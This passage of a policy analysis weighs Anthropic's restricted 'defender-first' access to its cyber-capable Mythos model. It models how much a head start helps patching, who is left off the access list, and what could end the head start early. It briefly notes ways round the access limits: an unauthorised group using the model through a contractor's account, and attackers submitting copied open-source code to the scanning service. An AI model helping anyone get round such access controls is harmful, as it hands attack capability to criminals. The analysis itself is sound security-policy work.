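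OpenAI's published results, such as its count of Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit, mostly describe what its models can do. These results don't show how many systems became safer. Glasswing's count of fixes, though disappointing, is therefore more useful for judging defender-first access.

### How long does the head start last?

The head start can't last long after a comparable model becomes available without restrictions. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four months overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models. These estimates are mostly shorter than the six months to a year that Zhang cites from earlier Epoch research. In June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months.

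These lags are measured on tests, and a model can match another's score without being as useful to a real attacker. They are still a reasonable guide to how long defenders have. An open model four months behind Mythos Preview would have appeared in early August, and one seven months behind in early November.

How much defenders can do in that time depends on how quickly they patch. Suppose that they patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. After a head start of *T* days, the share still exposed is

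(1/2)^(*T*/*h*)

If *h* is 60 days, a 120-day head start allows two halvings and leaves 25% exposed. A 210-day head start allows three and a half halvings and leaves about 9% exposed.

| Days to patch half of what remains | Exposed after 120 days | Exposed after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 60 | **25%** | **9%** |
| 120 | 50% | 30% |
| 260 | 73% | 57% |

Patching twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the head start. With a 120-day head start, cutting *h* from 60 days to 30 reduces exposure from 25% to 6%, a larger reduction than restricting the model for another three months would give. Unlike a longer restriction, faster patching also protects against attackers who already have good tools.

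The last row comes from a rough check against Anthropic's dashboard. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws had no known fix, and maintainers released 532 more fixes over the next 164 days. Even if all of those fixes had gone to flaws on the May list, about 65% of the list would have remained, which is equivalent to fixing half the remaining flaws every 260 days.

The real rate could be better, because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports and may have missed some fixes. It could be worse, because many of the fixes were probably for newer reports and users take time to install fixes. Either way, 60 days looks optimistic for volunteer-run software, though it may be realistic for a company that can update its own product automatically.

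Defenders also can't start patching on the first day. If they spend the first 30 days of a 120-day head start finding and checking flaws, they have 90 days left for repairs, and 35% of systems remain exposed instead of 25%.

By the same calculation, if a new protection against a biological threat took five years to reach half of a population, a 210-day head start would leave 92% without it. Defender-first access may still help scientists prepare, but a government that relied on it alone would need a head start of many years.

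### Who is left off the list

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Axios reported that organisations had already spent two months lobbying for a place. Choosing partners whose software affects 100 million people makes sense, because one repair protects many people. But a criminal can pick a school or a small clinic that runs obscure software, which perhaps nobody has scanned.

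People off the list can even be worse off for a while after a company releases a fix. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Guo and colleagues cite research in which AI agents exploited flaws that were already public. A clinic that updates its computers twice a year may therefore be in more danger just after a fix appears than before.

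Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects, but its *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. This restriction is understandable, because the scanner sends findings without human review and could overwhelm a struggling volunteer. It may also mean less help for the projects that need it most.

The quality of those unreviewed findings is uncertain. Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But VulnCheck says the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl is only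 one project, and its maintainer may define vulnerabilities more strictly. Still, each rejected report took time that could have gone to a real flaw.

A longer list would reach more defenders but would be harder to protect. If each member had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the head start, the chance of this happening at least once would be 18% with 200 members and 86% with 2,000. Foreign members can also lose access by government order, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

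### What could end the head start early

A theft could end the head start at any time. Outsiders can also benefit without the weights, as an unauthorised group did when it used Mythos through a contractor's access. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every 60 days. If attackers get the model after 120 days, 25% of systems are still exposed. A 20% chance that they get it after 30 days instead raises the average share exposed to 34%.

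Attackers could also find the same flaws with other tools. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and helped fix it well before Anthropic reported it. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

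The evidence suggests that Mythos had a real advantage, but a narrower one than the publicity implied. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so it was unusually good at carrying out a whole attack. But Anthropic accepts that public models can find many ordinary flaws. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, restricting Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic hoped, and leaving defenders off the access list did less harm than critics feared.

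Garrity treats the roughly 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as further evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. That is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The OpenSSL case is better evidence of independent discovery, but it can't show how common such discoveries are.

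Anthropic itself now thinks they are likely. In November it announced that it would publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, plans to go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's threat researchers had also just found a server with an attackers' tool for finding and weaponizing flaws.

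If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw, they have a 14% chance of finding it within 90 days but only 5% within 30. A shorter deadline reduces that risk if it makes maintainers act faster. If it doesn't, the details become public before the flaw is fixed. At the slow rate the dashboard suggests, maintainers would fix about 8% of flaws in 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows extensions for maintainers who are making progress, and many will probably need one.

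### Preparing for someone else's model

Restricting access can also leave defenders unprepared for a rival's model. A company that has never tested its network against the best available AI may not know which of its defences would fail. The danger is greatest if the rival's model arrives sooner than expected. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months, not years, away.

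Less than three months after Glasswing began, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, said its Fugu Ultra system could match Mythos by switching between publicly available models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Axios also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5 on key tests. Sakana was advertising its own product, and OpenAI's model was also restricted, so neither report shows that ordinary criminals had caught up. But defenders who were counting on six months had reason to hurry.

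The best reply from supporters of restriction is that defenders need the model's results more than they need direct access to it. Under Anthropic's August change, a Claude Security customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and suggest repairs but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access. The service could also protect many organisations that would never qualify to use the model directly.

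However, attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it as their own. The service therefore still depends on telling defenders from attackers. It also doesn't let a security team practice defending against a hostile model. For that, the team would still need supervised access to a strong model, or an outside tester who has it.
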